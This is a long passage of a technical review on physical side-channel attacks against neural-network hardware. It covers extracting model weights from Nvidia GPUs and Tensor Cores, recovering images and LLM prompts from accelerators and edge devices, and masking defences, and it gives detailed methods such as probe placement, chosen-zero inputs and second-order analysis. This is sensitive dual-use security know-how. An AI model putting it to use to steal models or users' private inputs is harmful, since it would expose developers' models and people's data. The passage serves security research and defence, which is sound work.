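Here m₁ and m₂ are the average readings in the two sets, s₁ and s₂ their standard deviations, and n₁ and n₂ the numbers of traces. If the weight does not affect the readings at some moment, t stays close to zero. A value above 4.5 or below −4.5 is the usual criterion for leakage. For the first weight of a kernel, 30,000 traces were enough for t to meet this criterion when the program starts its multiplications.

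A leakage test needs far fewer traces than CPA because it only has to show that the weight affects the signal, not find the weight's value. It can also give false alarms, since about three of 400,000 readings would pass the threshold by chance. The researchers therefore checked a few of the weights by correlation, and the results agreed.

To line up the traces, the researchers first stretched and compressed each one until all its patterns matched a reference. This helped them find when the leaks occurred but weakened the signal, so for the attack they instead shifted each raw trace until the short stretch around the target lined up.

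### Ten days of recording

The network was a version of EfficientNet-B0, a compact image classifier, with 16-bit floating-point weights on the Jetson Nano. The researchers assumed, as Batina and colleagues had, that every weight lay between −5 and 5. The 16-bit format can represent 35,330 values in that range, few enough to test them all without searching in steps or ignoring the last bits. When the correct candidate ranks first, the attack recovers the exact weight.

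The attackers sent random inputs, recorded one set of traces, and ran CPA on the partial sums for one weight at a time. The Hamming weight leakage model worked for some weights and the Hamming distance model for others. The number of traces needed varied a lot between weights. The bias of one kernel took 5 million, and 20 million were enough for every parameter. By the rule of thumb N ≈ (4/ρ)², 20 million traces correspond to a correlation ρ of about 0.0009.

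Recording the traces took ten days, and aligning them took another one or two. Calculating each weight then took six minutes, even with the researchers' own GPU software for CPA, which was typically ten times faster than an existing CPU program.

The paper reports extracting 9,564 parameters from the first two convolutional layers. At six minutes each, that would take about 40 days of calculation on one machine, though an attacker can divide the work among many. The paper describes the experiment as extracting a kernel from these layers, and its detailed results follow individual weights, such as 0.8223 in the first layer and −0.5137 in the second.

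These experiments used an untrained network with random weights. Qaiss and colleagues, who include three of the *BarraCUDA* researchers, later learned from them that the weights were spread evenly between −5 and 5. In a simulated network with similar weights, the numbers passing between layers overflowed the 16-bit format from the fourth layer on, and CPA failed there completely. Trained weights are mostly much smaller and don't cause this overflow.

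In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues expected that deeper layers would need no more traces than the first two, because the attack makes no assumptions about a layer's inputs. But in noise-free simulations by Qaiss and colleagues, a trained VGG-11 network needed 500 traces for its second layer, 1,000 for the third, 2,000 for the fourth and 5,000 for the fifth. Qaiss and colleagues also ran a simulation with the noise level from *BarraCUDA*, which recovered only about a third of a trained first layer's weights exactly. That simulation used fewer traces than the 20 million that *BarraCUDA* allowed, so the two results don't contradict each other, but trained weights do seem harder to recover.

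### Setting the other inputs to zero

On the Orin Nano, the researchers attacked 8-bit weights. The first layer received a greyscale image, which has one value per pixel, so each partial sum depended on only one new weight and the attacker had 256 candidates to test. This took 300,000 traces on average. The researchers report extracting 316 weights, none of which needed more than 3 million traces. They report that recording took one day.

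Processing 16 images at once raised the number of traces needed to only 500,000, although the number of threads rose 14-fold. The chip can run only a limited number of threads at once, so most of the extra threads ran later and increased the running time rather than the noise.

In most layers, the four-product instruction does mix four weights, so the attack relies on choosing the inputs. If the attacker sets the second, third and fourth inputs in the earlier example to zero, the register receives 3 × 4 = 12 instead of 41. The other three products are zero whatever their weights are, so the attacker has only 256 candidates to test for the first weight. The attacker then recovers the next weight by leaving a different input nonzero.

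The researchers tested this on a fully connected layer of 512 neurons with 784 inputs each, again with about 300,000 traces per weight. Every neuron in the layer receives the same inputs, so one set of traces works for all 512.

An attacker can choose the pixels of an image but can't directly set the numbers that reach the second layer. The researchers suggest solving equations for input images that make particular values in deeper layers zero, or recording traces for many more random inputs and keeping only those where ReLU happens to produce the zeros. They didn't test either method in deeper layers. They also couldn't recover the biases of the 8-bit network, which are 32-bit numbers with about 4.3 billion candidates each.

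Parallelism also limited an attack on a commercial accelerator that Gongye, Luo, Xu and Fei presented in 2024. The accelerator was an encrypted FPGA design running at 320 MHz with 8-bit weights. They used its electromagnetic emissions to recover the network's architecture and, by choosing the inputs, the weights of kernels in the first two layers. According to *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis*, the attack on weights worked only for kernels with one input channel and one output channel. Kernels with two channels were already harder because the accelerator processes channels in parallel. Real networks usually have dozens or hundreds of channels per layer.

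Attacks on other commercial accelerators have recovered less. In *AI Attacks AI*, Gupta, Jati and Chattopadhyay attacked a version of NVDLA, Nvidia's public accelerator design, that applies eight kernels in parallel. They trained neural networks to recognise features of the power traces and identified a small image network's number of layers, layer types and kernel sizes with more than 95% accuracy, but didn't recover its weights. They report that Won and colleagues had earlier attacked Intel's Neural Compute Stick, a plug-in accelerator, and found a correlation with binary weights but couldn't recover all of them.

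### Predicting sixteen results at once

*BarraCUDA* attacked the GPU's general-purpose circuits. Large networks mostly use Tensor Cores, separate circuits that multiply whole blocks of numbers in one instruction. *Kraken* was the first attack to recover weights from Tensor Cores.

The target was again a Jetson Orin Nano, with its GPU running at 920 MHz instead of 625 MHz. The researchers photographed the chip in infrared light, which passes through silicon, to locate the streaming multiprocessors. Each multiprocessor has four sections, each with its own Tensor Core and registers, and the researchers placed the probe above or close to one section.

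The Tensor Core instruction they studied multiplies a 16×16 block of inputs by a 16×8 block of weights. Each row of inputs comes from a different position in the image, and each column of weights belongs to a different kernel. All 32 threads of a warp are needed to supply the inputs and weights and store the 128 results.

In this design, each weight takes part in 16 results at the same moment, each with a different input. *BarraCUDA* had predicted the bit flips in one thread's register and treated the rest as noise. *Kraken* predicts the bit flips in all 16 registers that depend on the same weight and adds them up:

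P = HD(s₁, s₁′) + HD(s₂, s₂′) + ... + HD(s₁₆, s₁₆′)

HD is the Hamming distance, s₁ is the partial sum that the first register held before the instruction, and s₁′ is the partial sum that replaces it. The attacker calculates P for every candidate weight in every trace and correlates it with the signal as usual. If all registers contributed equally and independently, then by the rule of Brier and colleagues the correlation would be √16 = 4 times higher than for one register, and the attacker would need one-sixteenth as many traces. The results for the other seven kernels still add noise.

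Each result can depend on up to 16 weights, which would have 2¹²⁸ possible combinations. The program in this experiment used four weights per result, and the researchers set three of the four inputs to zero so that each result depended on one weight. An attacker who couldn't choose the inputs would have to test all 4.3 billion combinations of the four weights, and the researchers expect that this would also take more traces. Setting only two inputs to zero would leave 65,536 candidates for each pair of weights.

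*Kraken* used this method to recover all 288 weights in the first layer of a small two-layer network. It gives the average number of traces per weight as 300,000 in one sentence and 100,000 in the next, without explaining the difference. It compares the 100,000 with the millions that *BarraCUDA* needed, but the millions come from *BarraCUDA*'s floating-point attack and its hardest 8-bit weights. On the same type of board, *BarraCUDA* needed an average of 300,000 traces for 8-bit weights, so the improvement on a typical weight is threefold at best. However, *Kraken* attacked circuits that do more in parallel and run at a higher clock speed.

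A larger improvement came from using each weight more than once per trace. A kernel slides across the whole image, so the chip multiplies the same weight by new inputs at many different moments. Batina and colleagues had combined such moments within one trace to recover an input. The *Kraken* researchers combined them within each of many traces to recover a weight. They took the readings at two moments, x and y, added them together and squared the sum:

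c = (x + y)²

They then correlated c with the sum of the two predictions for those moments. They chose squaring because it worked best in their tests. With three moments combined, the correct value of the eighth weight in the first kernel had the highest correlation after about 10,000 traces. This was their best case, and the probe's position still mattered more than the number of moments. Every active multiprocessor leaked some weights, but some did not leak all of them.

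### A language model recorded from a metre away

The second half of *Kraken* uses an antenna in the room instead of a probe touching the chip. The target was an Nvidia RTX 4090, a powerful consumer graphics card, running Llama 3.2 1B, an openly available language model with about a billion weights.

At this distance, the researchers recorded the GPU's emissions around its 2,565 MHz clock frequency, where the signal's strength varies slightly with the data. They used a software-defined radio, which can shift the signal around one frequency down to a range where slow sampling is enough. It took 4 million readings per second, compared with 20 billion for the oscilloscope in the near-field attack. The equipment is simpler, but each reading spans more than 600 clock cycles, which heavily dilutes the effect of any single multiplication. The card's memory radiated more strongly than its processor,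 but the researchers expected the core clock to carry more information about the weights.

The researchers first ran leakage tests, which showed that both the model's inputs and its weights affect the signal. The input test used 50,000 recordings. To test the weights, they changed one weight in the first layer at random in half of the recordings and compared the two halves, using 300,000 recordings per test. The recordings also showed the repeated pass through the network for each token (a word or part of a word) that the model produces.

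The leakage test shows only that a signal exists at this range. It doesn't recover anything, and the researchers knew which recordings contained the changed weight because they had changed it themselves.

They tried to recover three weights, one from each of three matrices in the first layer. In this model, every result the Tensor Core stores combines eight weights. The researchers assumed the attacker already knew seven of them and searched only for the eighth. Nearly all such weights are between 10⁻¹⁰ and 1 in size, which left 5,106 candidates. From 100 cm away, through glass, they made 2 million recordings, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs, and averaged the repetitions to reduce noise.

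Out of 5,106 candidates, the attack ranked the correct value first for one of the three weights, fifth for another and twelfth for the last. A random ranking would place the correct value in the top twelve only about once in 400 attempts, so the signal did contain information about the weights. But the attack identified only one of the three weights, and it was given the values of seven neighbouring weights. At 25 cm without glass, half as many recordings gave better results. The researchers say that exploiting the far-field leak isn't practical yet.

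Choosing zeros doesn't work on a language model either. The model replaces each token with a fixed list of numbers from a table, so an attacker can change the whole list by choosing a different token but can't set individual numbers.

The researchers found a way around this that needs no zeros. If the attacker can keep seven of the eight inputs the same in every recording while the eighth varies, the seven products add up to a constant, which the attacker guesses together with the eighth weight. The constant is a 32-bit number, so this takes about 2⁴⁴ (18 trillion) guesses per weight, far fewer than 2¹²⁸. However, each token always maps to the same list of numbers, so the attacker also can't hold seven inputs fixed while varying the eighth. The researchers mention forcing the values with a laser but don't consider it very practical. The alternative is to attack the separate multiplications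 inside the Tensor Core, but nobody outside Nvidia has published how those circuits add up their products.

### An open model with a secret fine-tune

An attacker may not need to recover a billion weights. Many developers can't afford to train a language model from scratch, so they download an open one and adapt it to their own data. The attacker can download the same base model and needs to recover only the part the developer changed. *Kraken* assumes this situation for its far-field attack.

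A common way to adapt a model is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. The developer leaves a large weight matrix W unchanged and trains two narrow matrices, A and B, whose product is added to it:

W′ = W + B·A

If W has 2,048 rows and 2,048 columns, it contains about 4.2 million weights. With a rank of 8, A and B are each 2,048 long and 8 wide, and together contain 32,768 weights, less than 1% as many. The attacker also needs to know the inputs. Because the base model is known, the attacker can take a known prompt and calculate every number that reaches the first adapted layer without extracting anything.

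This makes the attack much smaller, but difficulties remain. The researchers attacked weights of the base model, not a LoRA adapter. They also assumed that the attacker knows seven of eight weights, but an adapter's A and B matrices are entirely secret at the start. An attacker would have to find the first seven weights before the method as tested could find the eighth.

Developers often add B·A to W before deploying a model because this makes it run faster. This further complicates the attack because the chip then never multiplies by A or B. Instead of finding a few thousand new numbers, the attacker has to measure the small difference between each weight in the matrix and its public version.

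Converting a model to 8-bit integers also helps the attacker slightly. A common method scales each block of weights so that the largest one becomes the largest available integer. An attacker who knows the block size therefore knows that every block contains a weight at the limit, though not which one. If a block holds the weights of a single neuron, the attacker can also tell the correct weights from their doubles, because doubling the largest would exceed the 8-bit range.

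### Two tests of how far the method reaches

GPU attacks succeed with a probe close to the right circuit. In *Influence of Parallelism in Vector-Multiplication Units on Correlation Power Analysis* (January 2026), Brosch, Probst and colleagues examined how much parallel work an attacker can tolerate when measuring only the chip's total power use. In the accelerator they studied, several neurons of a fully connected layer process the same input in the same clock cycle, each with its own weight.

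All the multipliers receive the same input, so their power use is partly correlated. A wrong guess for one neuron's weight can therefore correlate with the combined signal of all the others. Earlier estimates instead treated the other multipliers as independent noise, which an attacker can average away with more traces. More traces don't remove the correlation, for the same reason that they don't remove the ghost peaks of 2004.

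In simulations without measurement noise, the correct weight guess did better on average than the wrong ones with up to about 15 parallel multipliers. With more, some wrong guess did better. The researchers then built the circuit on an FPGA running at only 1 MHz and recorded 100,000 traces for each configuration. With one multiplier, about 20,000 traces were enough to find two weights at once. With eight or more multipliers, they couldn't recover any weights correctly.

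Even with a single multiplier, the right guess had only a slightly higher correlation than the best wrong one, about 0.79 versus 0.77. In the simulation, the correlations were 1 and 0.2. The first product of each neuron was useless as a target because the chip loads the next input at the same moment, which produced a stronger signal.

The researchers conclude that attacking larger accelerators requires a localised electromagnetic probe that captures only a few multipliers. *Kraken* is consistent with this. The eight kernels in its Tensor Core instruction also share their inputs, but the attack placed the probe next to one section of one multiprocessor and predicted 16 results together instead of one.

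An October 2026 attack by Fillo and colleagues recovered every bit of a 32-bit weight on a microcontroller from a few hundred traces, which shows how precise the method can be under favorable conditions. The chip ran at 7.37 MHz. It has hardware for floating-point multiplication, but the researchers' program used a software routine, which spreads each multiplication over many clock cycles. At the five most revealing moments, the absolute correlation between the signal and the Hamming weight of the product was between 0.74 and 0.93. The 20 million traces used in *BarraCUDA* imply a correlation about a thousand times smaller.

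Fillo and colleagues also didn't need to know the network's other weights. They changed the other weights at random 500 times while recording the practice traces, so that the templates wouldn't depend on them. But they attacked only the first weight that the program uses.

### Thousands of weights beside billions

| Attack | Chip | Weights recovered | Traces | What the attacker needed besides the architecture |
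|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BarraCUDA*, 16-bit | Jetson Nano GPU | 9,564 parameters, including biases, from two layers | Up to 20 million | Known inputs |
| *BarraCUDA*, 8-bit | Jetson Orin Nano GPU | 316 from one layer | 300,000 on average, up to 3 million | Known inputs, or chosen ones where results mix weights |
| *Kraken*, near field | Jetson Orin Nano Tensor Cores | 288 from one layer | 100,000 to 300,000 on average | Inputs chosen to be mostly zero |
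| *Kraken*, far field | RTX 4090 | One of three attempted | 2 million | Known inputs and seven neighbouring weights |
| Fillo and colleagues | Cortex-M4 microcontroller | One | 171 for 99% success | Chosen inputs and 50,000 practice traces |

The largest of these totals is about a hundred-thousandth of the weights in Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model by current standards. At six minutes per weight, one machine would need more than 11,000 years to calculate a billion weights, but the work divides easily among machines, and recovering 8-bit weights from 100,000 traces takes far less calculation than recovering 16-bit weights from 20 million.

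*Side-Channel Analysis of OpenVINO-based Neural Network Models* (Jap, Breier and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack on a much larger network, using simulated rather than measured leakage. The target was GoogLeNet, an image classifier with 6.8 million 8-bit weights and biases, as run by Intel's OpenVINO software. The reconstructed network's accuracy was within one percentage point of the original's. However, the simulation gave the attacker a separate signal for each product of a weight and an input, which an attacker doesn't have on a GPU or a large accelerator.

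Horvath and colleagues wrote in *BarraCUDA* that extracting a full model would take more computing power than they had, but that a well-funded company or a state could afford it. Given the later simulations, that looks optimistic for deep networks. Qaiss and colleagues' simulated attack on ResNet-18 cost more than $5,000 in computing, which is cheap for a valuable model, but it didn't recover the whole network.

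## Inputs read from accelerators, 2021 to 2026

Researchers trying to recover inputs have mostly attacked FPGAs and other small accelerators, whereas the attacks on GPUs targeted weights. Since 2021 they have progressed from recovering handwritten digits to recovering colour photographs, and they have learned to measure a chip's voltage without touching it. Most of these attacks don't use the victim's weights. They recover a silhouette, a likeness or a label, whereas earlier attacks on microcontrollers with known weights recovered actual pixel values.

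### Measuring voltage from inside the chip

Wei and colleagues measured power with an oscilloscope wired to the board. An attacker doesn't need one if their own circuit runs on the same FPGA as the victim's. Researchers have proposed letting several cloud customers share one FPGA so that less of it sits idle. The circuits would be logically separate but would draw current through the same supply wiring. When the victim's circuit draws more current, the voltage around it drops by a few millivolts, which slows nearby logic slightly because transistors switch more slowly at a lower voltage.

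The attacker measures this slowdown with a time-to-digital converter, a long chain of small delay elements. A signal enters the chain at one clock tick, and at the next tick a row of storage cells records how far it has travelled. The signal travels less far when the voltage is lower. Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, explains that attackers can build the chain from carry logic, the fast wiring that FPGAs provide for addition, because its delay steps are nearly equal.

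If each element takes 25 trillionths of a second and the signal normally reaches element 128, a voltage drop that slows the chip by 1% means the signal reaches only element 126 or 127. Because the change is only about one count, the attacker usually has to average many readings. Before the attack, the attacker adjusts a delay in front of the chain so that the signal stops near the middle and the count can rise or fall.

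The sensor consists entirely of ordinary FPGA logic, so a customer can load it as part of a normal design. Ring oscillators, loops of gates whose speed depends on the voltage, can also serve as sensors. Meyers notes that they take readings more slowly and are easier for cloud providers to detect and block.

This scenario depends on customers sharing a chip, but according to Etim and colleagues, Amazon's FPGA services still give each chip to one customer at a time.

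### A digit from 3,000 repetitions

In 2021 Moini, Tian and colleagues used such a sensor against a binarised network that classified MNIST digits (*Remote Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in FPGAs*). Their accelerator, like the one Wei and colleagues attacked, had a line buffer. The attacker knew the network's structure but not its weights, and aimed to separate the digit from its background.

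The sensor gives one reading for each pixel that enters the line buffer, so the first kernel produces 784 readings for a 28×28 image. The researchers averaged the readings over many runs on the same image. From each reading they subtracted the average of the ten cycles before it, which removed slow drifts in the supply voltage. They then separated the digit from the background with the same threshold rule that Wei and colleagues used.

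The researchers first tried this on a board designed for side-channel tests, where 100 runs were enough for a readable digit. On two ordinary development boards they used 3,000 runs. They scored each result by its Pearson correlation with the original over all pixels. For one digit on one of these boards, the score rose from 0.19 after 100 runs to 0.61 after 500 and 0.75 after 3,000. They recovered recognisable images of all ten digits.

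The sensor worked best right beside the accelerator. Moving the accelerator to the opposite side of the chip lowered the correlation from 0.745 to 0.594 on one board, but only from 0.678 to 0.646 on the other, so distance alone would be poor protection.

A longer version, *Power Side-Channel Attacks on BNN Accelerators in Remote FPGAs* (2020), reports a best similarity of 79% on local boards and 72% on Amazon's F1 cloud FPGAs. Because Amazon doesn't share these chips between customers, one party had to load both the sensor and the accelerator. The test shows that the sensor works on a cloud FPGA, but not that an attacker could get onto the same chip as a victim.

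The attack also needs the victim to process the same image thousands of times. Moini and colleagues consider this common in video processing, such as with surveillance footage. Horváth and colleagues' objection that no two frames are identical applies here too. A camera pointed at an empty corridor might produce nearly identical frames, but anyone walking through would blur in the average, and the attacker probably wants to see those people.

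### Colour photographs on a PYNQ-Z2 board

In October 2026 Etim and colleagues tried to recover colour photographs of 224×224 pixels, each with 64 times as many pixels as an MNIST digit. The target was a small part of a network running on a PYNQ-Z2 board: three 3×3 kernels, one each for red, green and blue, with weights from the first layer of VGG-19, a public image classifier. The attacker knew the architecture, how the circuit scheduled its work and when the calculation started.

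The researchers interpreted the voltage readings in two ways. In the first, they assumed that the voltage drop follows pixel brightness, so each position's readings translate directly into a shade. If the accelerator processes the three colours one after another, the attacker gets a separate trace for each and can rebuild a colour picture. If it processes them in parallel, which the researchers consider more common, the attacker gets only a greyscale picture, which the researchers then coloured using a ready-made machine-learning model.

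The paper calls this assumption idealised because power use depends on which bits switch, not on brightness. Brightness values of 127 and 128 look the same to the eye, but in binary 127 has seven 1 bits and 128 has one. The paper therefore treats the resulting pictures as a best case.

They scored the pictures in two ways. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) measures the average pixel error on a logarithmic scale:

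PSNR = −20 · log₁₀(e)

Here e is the root-mean-square error, with brightness running from 0 to 1. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares local patterns and contrast, and it is 1 for identical images. The averages over five test photographs were:

| Picture compared with the original | PSNR (dB) | SSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Original shrunk to 222×222 pixels and enlarged again, without any attack | 28.25 | 0.781 |
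| Greyscale picture from the voltage readings | 14.25 | 0.417 |
| The same with colours added by a model | 14.21 | 0.417 |
| Colour picture from three separate traces | 14.77 | 0.426 |

The first row shows the best score possible, since the attack recovers only 222×222 values and has to enlarge them, and the actual attacks score far lower. Their average PSNR of 14.4 dB corresponds to a root-mean-square error of about 19% of the full brightness range. A plain grey rectangle with the right average brightness would have the same PSNR on any photograph whose brightness has a standard deviation of 19% of that range, which is not unusual. The rectangle's SSIM would normally be much lower than the attacks', so SSIM is better evidence here that the attacks recovered the shapes.

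Etim and colleagues call separate colour traces the most important factor for a faithful picture. The pictures made with them looked sharper than the greyscale ones, but the average gain was only about half a decibel, and the greyscale attacks scored higher on one photograph.

They also tested simple patterns, which made it easier to see what the sensor picked up. Large blocks of black and white came out well, while fine checkerboards had clear errors. Smooth gradients turned into a few bands of grey, so the sensor could distinguish black from white but not neighbouring shades.

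### Classifying a picture by its Hamming weights

The second method matches the physics better. The attacker estimates the Hamming weight of each pixel, a number from 0 to 8, and multiplies it by 31 to spread the values over the usual brightness range. Ordinary classifiers haven't been trained on the strange-looking pictures this produces, so Etim and colleagues converted the 1.28 million training photographs of ImageNet, a standard image collection, into this form and trained five types of classifier on them.

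With exact Hamming weights computed in software, the classifiers chose the correct category out of 1,000 for 59% to 74% of 50,000 test images, compared with 0.1% for random guessing. An attacker who could measure Hamming weights accurately could therefore categorize most images from those weights alone.

The researchers tested only nine pictures with real voltage readings. For each of the six high-contrast pictures, at least one of their seven trained classifiers (five types, two of them at two stages of training) gave the right name. None correctly named any of the three low-contrast pictures. The best single classifier got four of the nine right, and the one that had been most accurate in software got two. An attacker wouldn't know which classifier to believe, so the paper's conclusion that an attacker could accurately predict the recovered images is too strong.

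The researchers also made the attack easier by modifying the accelerator so that its power use rose more strongly with each pixel's Hamming weight, the signal the second method relies on. They argue that this only amplifies existing leakage, but it means the experiment can't show how much an unmodified accelerator would leak.

The accelerator ran at 25 MHz, whereas accelerators on cloud FPGAs typically run at 100 to 300 MHz, and no other circuits were competing for power. The sensor's memory held only enough readings for half a picture, so the accelerator had to process each picture twice. Recording one picture took about 33 minutes, nearly all of it spent copying data off the board, which would take less time over a faster connection.

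An attacker may be able to work out the circuit's design from the same kind of sensor. *Side-Channel Extraction of Dataflow AI Accelerator Hardware Parameters* (Lomet, Salvador and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on the same type of board that identified how many units an accelerator ran in parallel and whether it used 4-bit or 6-bit numbers. It was right more than 95% of the time, and averaging four traces was enough to recover both fully. The attack didn't need the accelerator's inputs, and it worked while an ordinary operating system ran on the board's processor. However, it chose among eight known configurations and relied on 800 traces of each, recorded beforehand.

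### Trained reconstruction and a commercial chip

Other researchers have trained generative neural networks to reconstruct inputs directly from traces. The attacker records a device while it processes known images, trains the network to produce each image from its trace, then uses it to estimate unknown images from their traces. Huegle and colleagues used this method in 2023 to recover small greyscale images through an on-chip sensor. Meyers, a co-author of that work, reports that the method also reconstructs audio, and that the attacks still work under varying operating conditions and on different copies of the hardware.

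In *Leaking at the Edge* (2026), Pankner, Gnad and other members of the same group used the method to attack Google's Coral Edge TPU, a commercial low-power chip that runs neural networks in small devices. A buyer can't load a sensor onto this chip as they can with an FPGA, so the group recorded its electromagnetic emissions instead.

Their attacker has physical access to the device and can first record it processing known inputs. They trained a generative network on these recordings, using a loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) designed for the purpose. They report that it reconstructed images processed by networks of different architectures. The chip is the most realistic target among the image attacks because it was not designed for side-channel research or modified to leak more.

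### Naming a digit without recovering it

An attacker may be able to learn what an input image shows without reconstructing it. Horváth and colleagues ran an MNIST classifier on an FPGA board and recorded its electromagnetic emissions while it processed the test images. They could not tell the digits apart by looking at the traces directly. They labelled each trace with the digit in the image and used 90% of the traces to train and validate a second network, of a type designed to recognise speakers by their voices. This network classified 88.6% of the remaining 1,000 traces correctly.

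The attacker's network classified 125 of 127 ones correctly, but only 60 of 76 nines. The attacker didn't know the victim network's weights or architecture, but did have thousands of labelled traces from the same board running the same network, so what the attacker's network learned still depended on those weights. Someone who could only record traces of the victim's own images, without knowing what the images showed, would have no labels to train on.

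This attack infers a property of the input. Identifying one of ten digits conveys at most log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, while an MNIST image takes up 6,272 bits. Two sevens in different handwriting give the same result, so the attacker cannot reconstruct either image from it. The second network can only output digits, so it would output one even if the input were a picture of a letter.

The victim network classifies digits, and its last layer computes a score for each possible digit. If the traces included that step, the attacker's network could have learned to infer the digit from those scores rather than from the pixels.

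Leaking a label can still be serious. In Etim and colleagues' example of a medical network, learning that a scan belongs to the category "malignant" would be enough to harm a patient's privacy. *Real-world Edge Neural Network Implementations Leak Private Interactions* (2025) applies the same approach more broadly, training a model on labelled electromagnetic traces to predict private attributes of users' inputs.

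The attacks on accelerators differ mainly in what the attacker has to have in place of the weights:

| Attack | What the attacker relied on | What came out |
|---|---|---|
| Moini and colleagues | Network structure; up to 3,000 runs on the same image | Silhouette of a digit |
| Etim and colleagues, by brightness | Architecture, circuit design and timing; two runs on the same image | Rough likeness of a photograph, with real colour only if the chip processes colours separately |
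| Etim and colleagues, by Hamming weight | The same, plus labelled pictures of a similar kind | Category of some high-contrast pictures |
| Pankner and colleagues | Physical access; recordings for known images | Likeness |
| Horváth and colleagues | Labelled traces of the same network on the same board | Which of ten digits |

### How much of a likeness comes from the trace

Generative networks make results harder to judge. If an attacker learns from a trace only that the image shows a 7, a network trained on MNIST could still draw a typical 7. The drawing would be sharp, resemble the original fairly closely and pass the test of being recognised by a digit classifier, even though the trace leaked nothing else about the original. The more alike the training images are, the more detail the network can add that did not come from the trace.

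Etim and colleagues used a model to colour the pictures they recovered. The coloured pictures look convincing, but adding colour hardly changes their scores, and on three of the five photographs the scores get slightly worse. The researchers conclude that the model invented most of the colour. They also say that a colouring model trained on the same pictures it has to colour would do much better. That improvement would not come from the chip leaking anything more.

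Their comparison guards against this mistake by scoring the picture against the same original before and after the learned step. Testing on inputs unlike the training data also guards against it, as Wei and colleagues did when they applied a template built from digits to a mammogram. Test patterns such as checkerboards serve the same purpose. A stricter control would be to give the generative network a trace from a different image. If the output still scored well against the original, the score would mostly reflect what all the images have in common.

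In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recorded side-channel traces from a Raspberry Pi 5, a small computer, while it ran a version of Llama 3.2 1B on its CPU. At each step, the model condenses the text so far into a list of 2,048 numbers, called the hidden state, and multiplies it by a large matrix to score each of 128,256 possible next tokens. The matrix is public, so an attacker who can estimate the hidden state from a trace can do the same multiplication to identify the token.

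The researchers trained a network to make this estimate, using recordings of the model producing 50 words related to health and privacy. On new recordings of those words, the correct token ranked first 94.3% of the time. For 25 words left out of the training, the correct token never ranked first, even after the researchers improved the method. But its median rank was 54 out of 128,256, far better than chance, and wrong guesses tended to have related meanings, such as "doctor" and "patient" for "clinic". The traces therefore contain information about unfamiliar words, but the 94.3% figure applies only to words used in training.

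The researchers then tried to recover the user's prompt. They trained a second network on 2.7 million prompts and their hidden states, which they could calculate in software because the model's weights are public. Given hidden states estimated from traces, this network recovered the key word in 88.7% of 1,024 prompts, but the wording around it was different. For example, the network reconstructed a prompt telling the model to say "hello pregnancy" and nothing else as a polite request to echo that phrase.

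Alhalawani and colleagues excluded the original wording from the training data, so the network couldn't have memorised it. They report an average similarity in meaning of 0.82 between the recovered and true prompts, where 1 is identical. But the test prompts differed only in the key word, so a guess with the wrong word would probably have scored fairly well. The share of key words recovered is better evidence of what leaked, though that test doesn't cover words outside the set used in training.

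## Protections and the attacks on them, 2019 to 2026

To recover a weight by correlation, an attacker has to predict the numbers the chip is processing and know where in each trace it processes them. Masking makes the numbers unpredictable, and shuffling varies when they appear. Both methods come from cryptography. A newer method, suited only to neural networks, skips some multiplications at random, which changes both the numbers and their timing.

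### Splitting every input in two

Take a neuron with weights 3, −2 and 5 and inputs 4, 1 and 2, whose weighted sum is 20. A masked chip draws a random number for each input, say 9, 6 and 3, and subtracts it from the input, which leaves −5, −5 and −1. It then computes the weighted sum once for each set:

| Numbers fed to the neuron | Partial sums |
|---|---|
| 9, 6, 3 (random) | 27, 15, 30 |
| −5, −5, −1 (input minus random number) | −15, −5, −10 |

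Adding the two results gives 30 − 10 = 20, the correct answer. The two parts of each input are called its shares. An attacker who knows that the first input was 4 still can't test whether the weight is 3, because the chip now computes 27 and −15, which both depend on the 9 it drew, and it draws a different number on the next run.

Dubey and colleagues applied masking to the binarised network they had attacked on an FPGA. Their design, MaskedNet, splits each of the 784 pixels into two shares and sends the two sets of shares through the adder tree one after the other. The activation function was harder to mask because the chip has to find the sign of the total without adding the two shares. They built a chain of 19 small lookup tables that works out the carry one bit at a time, with a new random bit at every step. In the last layer, the chip checks whether one score, a₁ + a₂, is at least as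 large as another, b₁ + b₂. It compares a₁ − b₂ with b₁ − a₂ instead, which gives the same answer without combining two shares of the same score.

Negative numbers caused a problem that ciphers don't have. Cipher arithmetic usually wraps around, so 5 − 9 becomes 252 in 8 bits, and subtracting a random number makes the result look equally random for every input. A neural network needs real negative numbers, so the sign of the result depends on the input. Subtracting a random number between 0 and 255 gives a negative result in about 21% of runs for a pixel value of 200 and about 80% for a pixel value of 50. The researchers made the circuit compute the sign bit and its opposite side by side so that power use would be nearly the same for either sign. With 40,000 traces, a statistical test could still tell the signs apart.

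With the random numbers switched off, a correlation attack succeeded after about 200 traces. With them switched on, it failed even with 100,000. The protection cost a good deal of speed and space:

| | Unmasked | Masked | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock cycles per image | 3,192 | 7,248 | 2.3 times |
| Lookup tables (the FPGA's basic logic) | 20,296 | 55,508 | 2.7 times |
| Flip-flops (one-bit storage cells) | 18,733 | 33,290 | 1.8 times |
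| Memory blocks | 81 | 111 | 1.4 times |

The paper's abstract gives 2.8 times for speed and 2.3 times for area, which looks like the same two figures swapped.

The same group then masked the whole network, including the sign bit, in *BoMaNet* (2020). According to *Make Shuffling Great Again*, this made inference 3.5 times slower and the circuit 5.9 times larger. A later version used wrap-around arithmetic to make masking more efficient, but in 2024 another group broke a design of this kind through a power leak caused by heat.

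### Combining the two shares

A chip can hide a secret input bit by splitting it into two shares. The first share is a random bit, and the second is 1 if the secret and the random bit differ and 0 otherwise. Each share is random on its own, but together they determine the secret, because they are equal if it is 0 and different if it is 1.

If the chip handles both shares at the same moment and the signal equals the number of 1s in them, the signal is 0 or 2 for a secret of 0 and always 1 for a secret of 1. The average is 1 in both cases, so an ordinary correlation attack finds nothing. But if the attacker subtracts the average from each reading and squares the result, a secret of 0 always gives 1 and a secret of 1 always gives 0. If the chip handles the shares at different moments, the attacker instead subtracts the average at each moment and multiplies the two results.

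Dubey and colleagues broke their own activation function with this second-order attack after about 3,700 traces. They ran it mainly to show that 100,000 traces had been a fair test of the ordinary attack. Their board had little noise, and they expect all the attacks to need more traces on noisier hardware. Noise hinders second-order attacks most, because squaring or multiplying readings also magnifies the noise. A designer can split each number into three or more shares, which forces the attacker to combine at least as many readings, but every extra share adds overhead.

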